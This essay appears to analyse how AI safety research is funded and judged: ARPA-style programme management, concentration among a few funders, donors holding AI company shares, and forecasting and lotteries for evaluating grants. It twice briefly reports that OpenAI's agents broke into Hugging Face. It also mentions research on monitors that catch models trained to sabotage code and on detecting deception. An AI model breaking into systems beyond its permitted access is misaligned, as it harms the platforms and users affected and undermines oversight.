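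In the study of Howard Hughes investigators, scientists did better with more freedom, but the comparison was between the institute's patient funding and ordinary NIH grants, which involve little steering by anyone. It therefore didn't test freedom against active management. The NIH scientists were under pressure because they had to win renewal. Annual renewal that depends on progress towards the original plan, as at Schmidt Sciences, could create the same pressure without the benefits of an active manager. Schmidt Sciences staff might reduce that risk by judging what a team has learned rather than how closely it followed its plan.

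Extending projects, ARPA-E's most common response, may also be less useful in AI safety. A battery is still useful if it takes an extra six months to develop, but a test designed for one generation of AI models may be out of date by then. It would often make more sense to let the team finish on time and apply again with a plan for newer models.

### Which AI safety questions suit the ARPA model

Azoulay and colleagues recommend the ARPA model only for mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies that existing firms and funders would not advance without help. They add that managers must be able to break the mission into measurable goals.

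Their examples show how restrictive these conditions are. ARPA-E's grid electricity storage programme required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which the industry then adopted as its benchmark. But they think the NIH's BRAIN Initiative may be unsuitable because it aims to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, and nobody can measure how well scientists understand it. They also contrast energy with drug development. A small drug company can usually sell a promising treatment to a larger one, which will pay for the later trials, whereas a company with a new energy technology may need huge sums for its first plant and must immediately compete with established suppliers.

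An interpretability programme to understand what happens inside AI models in general would have the same weakness as the BRAIN Initiative. Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot on deception, however, has a goal that a manager could measure, which is for its tools to beat methods that don't look inside the model. A team could meet that goal without making future models any safer, but the manager would at least know whether to continue.

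The condition about private companies also holds for only part of the field. A funder has little reason to organise a programme around methods that make a commercial chatbot more reliable, since AI companies will pay for those and can add software to their products without building a factory. A directed programme could help more by producing a cheap, well-tested version of a method that slows a model down or might delay its release.

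How a funder should steer research probably depends most on the speed of feedback. The table gives some examples, and its last column is a tentative extrapolation from the studies of other fields.

| Question | When researchers would know | What this suggests for the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Can a monitor catch a model that researchers have trained to sabotage code? | Weeks | Set a measurable goal, fund rival approaches and stop the weak ones early |
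| Does a safety test predict how a model will behave in ordinary use? | Months, after people have used the model | Set the topic, but expect to change the tests and milestones |
| Will a method for supervising AI work on systems far more capable than people? | Perhaps not until such systems exist | Give several researchers with different ideas long grants, and ask outside experts to review the reasoning |

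The last row is the hardest to support with evidence. Long grants worked for scientists who could test their ideas, and ARPA-E's directors had technical targets. On a question with no feedback, the manager and the scientist may both be wrong for years without finding out. Funding several approaches at least keeps the field from depending on one person's guess.

Even where the conditions hold, adopting only part of the ARPA model might not bring even part of its benefit. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that its elements depend on each other. An agency that lets managers pick risky projects also needs to let them change or end those projects, or it will keep paying for the ones that fail. Nobody has tested this properly, but it matters for private safety funders, which have copied the manager's freedom to choose projects much more fully than the duty to follow up on them. A foundation that pays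 upfront for a risky three-year project takes on the risk of the ARPA model without its main way of limiting losses.

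## What goes wrong when a few people set the research agenda

Funding several approaches protects a field from one person's mistake only if the people choosing them don't all make the same one. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the money in Manifund's table of large AI safety funders for 2025 and expects to supply about 55 per cent in 2026. Philosophers of science have studied for decades when this kind of concentration harms research, mostly using simple mathematical models.

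### Why some researchers should pursue the weaker idea

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or make guesses with toy models. They all agree that X-rays offer the better chance, so they all use them. They never find the structure, because only the toy models would have worked. Each chemist chose sensibly, but as a result nobody tried the other method.

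Kitcher calculates the best way to split researchers between methods from how promising each method is and how fast its chances improve as people join. Suppose there are 100 researchers. The better method has at most a 50 per cent chance of success, the weaker one at most 30 per cent, and they can't both succeed. With *n* people, a method reaches a fraction 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁵ⁿ of its full chance. The first ten people give it 39 per cent of its full chance, while the last ten of a hundred add less than 1 per cent. If all 100 use the better method, they have about a 50 per cent chance of finding the answer, compared with 74 per cent if 55 use it and 45 use the weaker one.

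Researchers competing for credit can reach nearly the same split without a manager. If everyone on the successful method is equally likely to get the credit, some people will leave the crowded method for the empty one. In this example they would settle at about 66 and 34, with a 73 per cent chance of success. Michael Strevens later argued that science's practice of rewarding only the first discoverer also encourages people to spread out.

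These arguments assume that researchers choose their own projects. Avin points out in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* that a central funder decides which possible projects happen. An AI safety researcher who spots a neglected idea and a chance of fame still needs someone to pay their salary while they work on it.

Kevin Zollman studied how scientists influence one another through their results. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe his main example, the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, so they blamed acid. The study was flawed, but its conclusion stood until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned it in the 1980s. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who communicated less took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the right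 answer, because some of them kept testing the unpopular idea.

That result depends on the numbers used in the simulations. Zollman had compared a treatment that works 50 per cent of the time with one that works 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran similar simulations with a wider range of numbers. With six scientists, the advantage of communicating less had practically vanished once the better treatment worked 53 per cent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that telling scientists to communicate less is bad advice, but that a temporary variety of views helps in many different models. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, adds that variety helps only when the problem is hard enough.

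Some AI safety questions are surely hard enough for a variety of approaches to matter. For example, few people study how to control systems far more capable than themselves, and the evidence is ambiguous. Variety matters less when a team can test a monitor in a few weeks and see whether it works.

### Five managers who may share one view

Suppose each of five programme managers backs one approach and has a 30 per cent chance of choosing one that works. If they choose independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 per cent.

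Now suppose that 60 per cent of the time all five follow the same view, perhaps because they all trust the same senior researcher. On those occasions five managers are no better than one. The chance of at least one success becomes:

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 83% = 51%

A single manager who is right half the time would do almost as well. Adding managers therefore helps much less if they learned the field from the same people. AI safety funders have reason to worry about this, because they hire from one another and one person sometimes leads two funds. Nobody has measured how often their managers agree, so the 60 per cent figure is only an illustration.

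The example also assumes that every manager can pay for a full attempt. Kitcher considers a second kind of method, which makes little progress until enough people work on it, then improves quickly and levels off. The table applies his formula for such methods to the same 30 per cent chance, with the money divided equally between independent bets.

| Total money | One bet | Two bets | Five bets |
|---|---|---|---|
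| Enough for one full attempt | 30% | 28% | 15% |
| Enough for two full attempts | 30% | 51% | 43% |
| Enough for five full attempts | 30% | 51% | 83% |

If there is only enough money for one full attempt, splitting it five ways halves the chance of success. The largest AI safety funders probably have enough money for the bottom row. But a full attempt also needs capable researchers, who are scarcer than money. A subject with ten of them might do better with one strong team than with five pairs.

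### Researchers who write what funders want

Relabelling existing work to fit a call for proposals may do little harm if the research stays the same. The damage is greater when a researcher drops a better idea because no funder has asked for it.

Suppose a foundation announces that it will give priority to research on detecting deception, and 60 of its next 100 applications are about deception. A manager could easily conclude that researchers consider the subject especially promising, when many of them chose it because of the announcement. If the manager then increases funding for this research, students will choose it for their first projects, and some of them will later become reviewers and grantmakers. After a few years, much of the field's apparent agreement may be a result of the original announcement.

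Simon Flexner made much the same objection to Warren Weaver's programme in 1934. It is hard to test, since a funder's chosen subject can also grow simply because the funder chose well. One useful check would be to ask applicants, in an anonymous survey, what they would study with unrestricted money.

### Criticism that nobody publishes

A researcher who thinks the main funder is wrong has to weigh the value of saying so against the risk of losing the next grant. If no one criticises a large programme in public, a new donor may mistake the silence for expert approval and add money to it.

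When researchers keep quiet to protect their funding, they leave little evidence of it. A comment on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* describes one encouraging case. The commenter had published a post that was fairly critical of Coefficient and most other AI safety funders. After three calls with Coefficient, the commenter believed it was capable of funding the research they cared about. But a laboratory that receives most of its budget from Coefficient has much more to lose by criticising it.

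### Work that managers can't judge

Avin used a computer simulation to study what happens when a funder can recognise good work only in familiar subjects. Possible projects form a landscape where similar projects lie close together and a project's height is the value of its results. The funder can estimate the height only near places where someone has already worked. When researchers finish a project, its value drops to zero, since nobody needs to discover the same thing twice. A major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable but creates a new hill elsewhere.

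Avin's simulation covered 50 years, with grants lasting two to seven years. On large landscapes of possible projects, choosing projects at random produced more valuable research than choosing the best ones the funder could see, which was how Avin modelled peer review. Avin also tried spending half the money on the best visible projects and half on random ones outside the funder's view. This did better than peer review even when the funder could see about twice as far as Avin thought realistic.

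The simulation assumes that all scientists are equally able and that no project can do harm, and both assumptions favour the lottery. The simulated funder also waits for applications, whereas a real programme manager can spend a week talking to people in an unfamiliar subject. Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model. Still, the model captures the real difficulty that a funder learns about promising subjects mainly by paying for work in them.

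The Coefficient colleague who credited Jake Mendel with the technical team's better grants in theory and interpretability also suspected that the team was still neglecting other subjects of similar size and value, and that it would need new specialists to start funding them. Mendel tells readers that if Coefficient isn't funding something they want, the likely reason is a lack of staff time or expertise rather than a considered decision against it.

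The critic who had the three calls is harsher, saying that most of Coefficient's grantmakers lack good technical models of the hard parts of alignment, though Mendel and some others understand a fair amount. The hard parts are presumably the reasons why methods that work on today's AI systems might fail on much more capable ones. The critic thinks one grantmaker who really understood these problems could roughly double the amount of well-directed money. The critic also partly blames the people who do understand them for often explaining themselves badly to experimental researchers.

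Neither side is neutral. Coefficient was recruiting, and the critic wants more money for a particular way of thinking about alignment. They disagree about how good the existing grants are, but both think Coefficient funds what its staff can judge. That claim is more convincing because an insider and a critic both make it. Since the complaint was made in late 2025, Coefficient has given $160 million to Resolution, which is willing to look for evidence that alignment is hard, so the gap may have narrowed.

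### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could bring in many new donors. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of money:

- Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns;
- employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion, which Anthropic will match with up to three shares for each one;
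- the seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, or about $112 billion at the listing price.

The first two add up to about $144 billion with the company's match. The founders' promise isn't legally binding, and the company describes such pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, but 1 per cent of the $144 billion would be more than Coefficient expected to give to the field in 2026.

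The new donors could make the field less dependent on one funder. Pollard reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to have "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth of philanthropy. But the new donors have worked at the same company and may share many of the assumptions common there, and even a thousand donors who usually follow one view would have the same weakness as the five managers.

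Donors who own shares in AI companies have a financial interest in what researchers find. A donor with Anthropic shares may lose money if a grantee discovers a serious flaw in one of its models, and gain if its safety methods look sound. This can matter even when the donor is honest. Someone who has spent years developing a method may sincerely believe it deserves more research than a rival's.

Existing funders face this problem. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. But if the non-profit uses the shares to pay for grants, its budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position because much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI.

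Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much investors think those companies are worth. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient's money. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a crash, this scrutiny could shrink just as companies were looking for costs to cut.

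Some safety researchers see Anthropic as a threat. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, calling for a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. A researcher who agrees with them might not ask an Anthropic employee for a grant. But the protesters included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, so its present and former staff don't all think alike.

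Groups that judge AI companies need the most independence from them. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects that SaferAI, which rates AI companies, has as its main funder Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its rating method. The newsletter accepts that three downgrades suggest the ratings aren't simply friendly, but complains that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest, so readers can't judge for themselves.

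### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Money can slant a field without changing anyone's conclusions. Holman and Bruner show this with a model and examples from the history of medicine. A company only has to find honest researchers whose methods tend to give results it likes, and fund more of their work.

Suppose ten laboratories test AI models with a strict method and ten with a lenient one, and each publishes two papers a year. If a donor's grants then double the output of the lenient laboratories, two thirds of the field's papers will use the lenient method, even though no researcher has changed their mind or hidden a result. Universities that hire people with many publications will spread the lenient method further.

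Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make this bias worse unless it comes with restrictions. The likely reason is that an independent funder who rewards a strong publication record will pick the laboratories that the company has already helped. A philanthropy that wants to correct the bias therefore has to look at which methods are losing support, as well as who is most productive.

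### What outside critics say

People outside the field have long complained that a small group of donors created it. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said public distrust of AI was manufactured. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who estimates that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation argues that such money has influenced research, public debate and legislation, citing California's failed AI safety bill, SB 1047, as an example.

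Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, blames the AI companies instead. He argues that they defend themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks, and compares them with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm.

These critics disagree about whose interests the money serves. They also write more about advocacy and public debate than about technical research, and tracing a claim to its donors doesn't show that it is false. Sacks himself opposed strict regulation of AI. But the critics are right that a few donors paid for much of the field. Even a sound result may not persuade a sceptical legislator who knows that everyone involved had the same funder.

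### Why a small field may still need coordination

Replacing managers with peer-review panels wouldn't necessarily broaden the agenda, since reviewers also tend to mark down unusual proposals. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, as Avin describes it, scores fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms were new.

Variety also has drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor point out that every researcher testing a poor idea is one fewer working on a better one, and that groups can become so divided that they never agree, even when the evidence is good. Companies can exploit the disagreement to delay regulation. So the aim is to have enough variety for long enough to find out which ideas work.

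Wu and O'Connor suggest that funding bodies give most of their money to the most promising ideas and reserve small amounts for unlikely ones. A large funder may be well placed to do this, because it is easier to arrange when only a few funders have to agree. A dozen small funders might all back the favourite, each assuming that someone else will pay for the alternatives. Kitcher argues that one scientist who switches to a neglected method may achieve nothing alone, but a laboratory director who moves a whole team can make the method worth trying. A programme manager can do the same by funding several groups at once.

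Coordination can also go too far. *Centralization and Scientific Progress* describes a large study by Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans, who found that centralised scientific communities in biomedicine were less likely to produce results that others could replicate. The study examined how researchers are connected, so it doesn't show that having one funder is harmful. But it is a reason not to put all of a programme's teams in close contact, particularly if they are meant to check one another's results.

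The case for a dominant funder depends on whether it will pay for ideas that its own staff expect to fail. Its managers also have to identify those ideas, and the people best able to help them may be researchers they have never funded.

### Ways to keep the agenda open

The most direct remedy is to give separate budgets to several managers with different backgrounds, who shouldn't need one another's approval for every grant. Even where only one colleague has to agree, as at Coefficient, a grantmaker may avoid ideas that every colleague finds strange. Coefficient could let each grantmaker make a few grants a year without a colleague's agreement. Managers should still share what they learn, because cutting communication worked badly in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations.

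Separate donors protect a field better than different managers who rely on the same donor. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several fields, including research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Different managers at Open Philanthropy could not have reversed that decision, because Good Ventures was their main donor. Longview, which has other donors, supports such research.

In regranting, a funder gives a budget to someone outside its staff, who chooses the grants. This suits researchers who know a neglected subject but don't want to leave their jobs. Manifund hosts such budgets on its public platform, so outsiders can see at least some of what regranters choose. Regranting is still small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's budgets for about 40 people total $16 million to $20 million, or about 1 per cent of what the largest funders expect to give in 2026. Regranters may fund their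 friends, so they should disclose personal and financial ties. Each also has too little money to build a large team easily.

Fixed terms for programme managers bring in new opinions only if the funder looks beyond the departing manager's circle for a successor. They can also hurt unpopular research, which may depend on one manager's support. Wu and O'Connor recommend long grants for laboratories that keep a less promising idea alive. A manager could serve three years but make a few five-year grants, so that the next manager can't drop the research immediately.

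Publishing disagreements would take little effort. A grantmaker who thought a large programme was a mistake could write a short dissent to appear beside the announcement. It should address the research subject rather than individual applicants, whose careers a public rejection could damage. *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* proposes a public list of good projects that a funder turned down, modelled on one kept by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, which includes Apple and Google. Bessemer can recognise its mistakes because other investors funded those companies. If the dominant funder in AI safety rejects a good project, the project may never happen, and nobody will know to put it on the list.

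Funders could also set aside some money for open applications on any subject, which few of the largest now accept. This wouldn't help much if the same staff then rejected everything unfamiliar, which is why Avin's mixture used a lottery. Staff would first remove proposals that were incompetent or dangerous, then draw winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has piloted a lottery of this kind. Staff can still be biased when screening, and Wu and O'Connor cite a warning that this could preserve existing racial gaps in funding. AI safety funders would have to screen with particular care, because some proposals could make AI systems more dangerous.

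None of these measures removes a donor's financial interest in a company's share price. A philanthropy can reduce that interest by selling its shares as soon as the rules allow and investing the money elsewhere. It would give up any later rise in the price, but its budget would no longer depend on a company its grantees may need to criticise. Until then, it could let people who hold no shares in the company choose the grants for research on it.

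## How to tell whether a programme worked

A donor who gives separate budgets to several managers will eventually want to know which of them did well. Whether a catastrophe happens is almost no help in judging this. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, which would be a large effect for one programme. If there has been no catastrophe twenty years later, that is hardly any evidence that the programme helped, because the outcome was 90.1 per cent likely with the programme and 90 per cent likely without it. A catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the programme had failed, and might come too late for anyone to use the lesson.

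Smaller incidents give funders more feedback. For instance, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a funder could check whether any monitor it had paid for would have caught them. But much AI safety research concerns systems more capable than today's, and for that work funders have to rely on substitutes for such feedback.

### Substitutes for the final goal

Papers and citations are the easiest results to count. They show that a team finished something and that other researchers noticed, but not that the finding makes AI safer. A weak test may collect hundreds of citations because it is easy to run.

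It can also be unclear whether a grant paid for a paper. Schmidt Sciences' *2025 report publications*, a selection of its grantees' work, includes two papers from its AI safety programme. One is dated 18 March 2025, five weeks after the foundation announced the programme's first awards. The grant can't have paid for much of that research unless the money arrived well before the announcement.

An AI company's use of a method is better evidence, because its engineers have to spend time and computing power on it. But companies more readily adopt methods that need little of either, and tests whose results are likely to reassure rather than embarrass them. If donors judge a manager by adoption, the manager has a reason to favour research that companies would have paid for anyway. Companies also keep much of their safety work private, so the manager may never learn that one of them is using a grantee's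 method.

Some programmes count the researchers who enter the field and stay. Over 80 per cent of MATS alumni have reportedly done so, and Coefficient Giving says they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. But MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and many people that good would have entered the field anyway. If 60 per cent of the applicants it narrowly rejected now worked in the field too, MATS would have made the difference for only about 20 in every 100 alumni. The count also doesn't measure whether the researchers do useful work.

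Replication, in which a second team repeats an experiment, catches mistakes and lucky findings that the other measures miss. But a trivial result can also replicate, and a company may withdraw a model before anyone repeats the experiment on it. Checking whether the result holds for next year's models is often more useful.

Experts can weigh all of this together a few years later, but by then they know which ideas became popular, and in a small field many of them will have taken money from the same funder. Some ratings are almost circular. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives examples of forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff made about their grants, including an 80 per cent chance that "we will want to renew" the grant. That forecast mostly tests whether a grantmaker can predict the funder's own opinion.

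### What funders have published about their results

In March 2026, Coefficient's chief executive listed the organisation's biggest wins. According to the list, its global health grants have saved over 100,000 lives, and its farm animal work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion animals. The chief executive gave no such figure for AI, but credited Coefficient with jump-starting the field from 2015 and supporting people who went on to do "field-defining work". The claim about jump-starting the field is plausible, since very few philanthropists were interested then. But it is about the field's growth, and the danger from AI could have grown just as fast.

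When Coefficient Giving announced its growth in 2026, it called the amount it gives a "proxy" for how many exciting opportunities it is finding, and said that moving money was not the goal. The amount measures the staff's enthusiasm before the research starts. Most of the organisation's grants over $20 million for AI safety and other catastrophic risks date from 2026, so it is too early to judge them by results.

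Coefficient's forecasts are more informative. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016. Grantmakers could add predictions to a grant's write-up, such as a 70 per cent chance that a group would have staff in two more countries by a certain date, and score them later. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions across all the causes they funded, and 1,345 had come due. Prieto analysed the 743 that staff had marked true or false.

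The predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events staff gave a 30 per cent chance happened about 30 per cent of the time. The exception was predictions made with over 90 per cent confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were just eight of them.

A forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every event the same middling chance, so calibration is not enough. The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. Untrained volunteers in their first year of a well-known forecasting tournament scored 0.21, though on different questions.

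So the grantmakers knew roughly how uncertain they were but were not very good at predicting which grants would go well. Prieto reports that Luke Muehlhauser suspected this was because telling likely events from unlikely ones takes careful research, whereas staff spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. The results may also overstate their accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Many of the published examples concern hiring and similar steps, and a grantmaker could predict all of those correctly and still choose research that doesn't matter.

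Schmidt Sciences has published less about how its AI safety grants turned out. Its *2025 Impact Report*, the foundation's first, profiles selected grantees and is "not a comprehensive accounting" of what the foundation supports. If the foundation has evaluated its first 27 AI safety projects, it doesn't appear to have released the results.

When Schmidt Sciences announced the projects, it had two clear aims, to get "concrete, implementable technical methods" for testing language models and to bring underused academic expertise into the field. An evaluator could therefore count how many of the 27 teams produced a test that people outside the team now use, and how many of the lead researchers were new to AI safety.

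### The dispute over scoring rules

In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety funders can't learn from their choices because they don't use written scoring rules. The post is about grants for governance and advocacy, not technical research. Its author was a disappointed applicant, whose group had sought money from all five funders criticised in the post and had stopped operating because it couldn't pay its staff.

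The author had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their income. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the scores were public. Applicants knew what the funder wanted, and a judge could favour a friend only by lying about specific facts.

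The AI safety funders' rejections contained no scores. Open Philanthropy had published six criteria for governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but its rejection letter seemed to address only about half of them. The post argued that a malaria charity can choose informally for a while because it will see whether cases fall, but AI governance funders get no such feedback. It proposed that funders score each criterion but be allowed to overrule the total if they explain why. The author thought Open Philanthropy could pay for this with roughly half a per cent of what it gave for AI governance.

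Most of the funders' replies are known only from the author's account. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how many "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe, each grant would prevent, but had come to think such estimates too hard to get right. A third grantmaker worried that applicants would game the scoring. For example, an advocacy group that earned points for meetings with Congress could hold hundreds of useless ones. The author proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too. Open Philanthropy's letter did give reasons, chiefly doubts about the group's political skill and lobbying record.

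The complaint about vague rejections is fair. The claim that funders can't learn without scoring rules is weaker. A funder learns by comparing its recorded judgements with what happened later, and forecasts work as well as scores for this. Open Philanthropy had been recording forecasts for nine years. Points also suit housing better than research. An inspector can count apartments, but a points system for theories of alignment would probably reward whatever was easiest to count. Even at NIH, where reviewers have far more experience, scores only weakly predict results.

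*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests an easier reform. A funder would record why each application did well or badly and publish only the totals, such as the share it rejected for not pursuing its AI safety objectives. Applicants would learn something without any individual being publicly rejected.

### Recording judgements before the grant

A better evaluation could start with three forecasts for each serious application, including the ones the funder rejects. The first is the chance that the project will happen without this grant. The second is the chance that, if the funder funds the project, someone outside the team will be using the result in three years. The third is the chance that independent experts will then rank it among the best tenth of the portfolio. The funder can check the first forecast by looking at what happened to the applicants it rejected. This would directly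 test Hazell's claim that organisations like Coefficient have a strong record of "counterfactually seeding" organisations and careers.

A forecast has to be worded precisely. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to judge. A forecast that a laboratory will "advance interpretability" would also be too vague to judge after three years. Somebody other than the grantmaker should score the forecasts.

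Colleagues should also make their forecasts separately before they discuss the grant. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy's AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never settled these disagreements by majority vote. Such disagreements can help show whose judgement is better, but only if both opinions are on record. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where people who don't work for funders could build a similar public record, which might also help funders find new grantmakers.

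### Near misses, lotteries and outside review

Forecasts show whether a manager predicts well. To find out whether the grants made a difference, the funder has to compare the projects it supported with similar ones it did not. If it has recorded scores, it can compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The Long-Term Future Fund might be able to do this, because its managers have scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. They say the scores are imprecise except near the threshold, but the comparison relies mainly on scores in that range.

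A lottery among only the proposals that are too close to call would give a cleaner comparison, because the winners and losers should be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. A funder with plenty of money may dislike refusing projects it could afford. But Coefficient says it expects to keep rejecting good proposals, so it must already be making some nearly arbitrary choices.

This would measure the effect of the grants, not of the manager. To test the manager's choices, the funder would also have to fund some projects that reviewers liked and the manager would have rejected, which ARPA-E never did. To test the manager's steering, the funder could have the manager work closely with a randomly chosen half of the funded projects and leave the rest alone.

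After three years, reviewers from outside the funder's circle would judge the results. The funder should let someone other than the manager choose the reviewers, show them every project, not just the successful ones, and, where possible, hide who won the lottery. The reviewers could also check which steps of the original case for each project had held up. In its 2026 call, for example, Schmidt Sciences asked for "a plausible argument" that the research would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI.

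Outsiders can do some of this without the funder's help. They could draw a random sample of grants from Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants. They would still need the funder to tell them about rejected applicants.

### How many projects a fair test needs

Suppose a project counts as a success if someone outside the team is using its results after three years. Without a grant, 30 per cent of teams manage this in some other way, and a grant raises the share to 50 per cent. That would be an impressive effect. By convention, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size (its power), and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when there is none. These two requirements correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

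*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 91

A study would need about 91 funded projects and 91 unfunded ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent. Schmidt Sciences' first round had 27 funded projects. With another 27 for comparison, a study would have only about a one in three chance of detecting that rise. The grants would have to raise the success rate to about 66 per cent for a study of that size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A critic therefore couldn't conclude that the programme had failed just because such a study found no significant difference.

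Larger rounds also have too few applications for a reliable comparison. UK AISI announced 60 grantees from 101 finalists in the first round of the Alignment Project. Even if it had drawn the 60 at random, a comparison with the other 41 would have had only about a 55 per cent chance of detecting the same effect. Manifund counted 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient in 2025. If 60 applications a year were close calls, Coefficient would need about three years of lotteries to reach 182 applications. Smaller funders would have to agree on one definition of success and combine their results.

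The numbers grow quickly if the effect is smaller or success is rarer.

| Success rate without the grant | Success rate with the grant | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 91 |
| 30% | 40% | 354 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

Other funders make the problem worse. If half the losing teams found the same money elsewhere, 40 per cent of them would succeed instead of 30, and the study would need 385 projects in each group to detect the smaller difference. That difference would still be the right answer to the funder's question, since a grant that someone else would have made has less counterfactual impact.

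Testing a manager against a panel is also expensive. If the two agreed on half of their choices, only the other half could show whose judgement was better. Each would need to choose 182 projects to get 91 that the other didn't choose, so the funder would have to pay for 273 in all. At the average size of Schmidt Sciences' first awards, that would cost about $100 million, which few funders other than Coefficient could afford.

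### When a few results matter most

A success rate is the wrong measure if a manager is meant to find a few exceptional projects. Suppose each project has a 1 per cent chance of a major breakthrough under an ordinary manager and 2 per cent under an excellent one. With 27 projects, the excellent manager has a 42 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough, compared with 24 per cent for the ordinary one. A donor who kept only managers whose projects had produced a breakthrough would dismiss the excellent one more often than not.

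Lotteries don't help much here. Coefficient's chief executive writes in a letter that many of its best grants were far above its usual standard once staff had found a founder or helped to build the organisation, so those grants would never enter a draw among close proposals. The chief executive adds that some of the most successful grants hadn't looked especially promising at the start, so forecasts may miss them as well.

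The alternative is to study a few important results in detail and trace what the manager changed. For example, Coefficient's staff present the verification company Theorem as a success. A case history would start with the founders' original plan, then use dated emails, budgets and drafts to see when the plan grew and who suggested expanding it. The investigator would ask what other offers the founders had, and talk to rival companies and to investors who turned the founders down. If a competitor was already building much the same thing, the grant mattered less, however well Theorem does.

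An evaluator can bias case histories by choosing favourable cases. Outside experts could instead list the ten most useful advances in AI safety over the past five years, then trace who paid for each and what the money made possible. A funder that claims to have shaped the field should appear often in the results, and for more than routine renewals. The evaluator should also study a random sample of the programme manager's failures to see whether the manager gave the same advice as in the successes. If urging founders to think bigger worked once and led to collapse four times, the success looks more like luck.

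Historians still disagree about how much Warren Weaver contributed to molecular biology, even with the Rockefeller Foundation's archives. But Weaver's officers at least kept diaries of their conversations. A programme manager today could write a page at the start of each grant about what the researchers had planned, what the manager persuaded them to change and what would probably have happened otherwise. The researchers should write their own version separately, because after three successful years each side is likely to remember the good ideas as its own.
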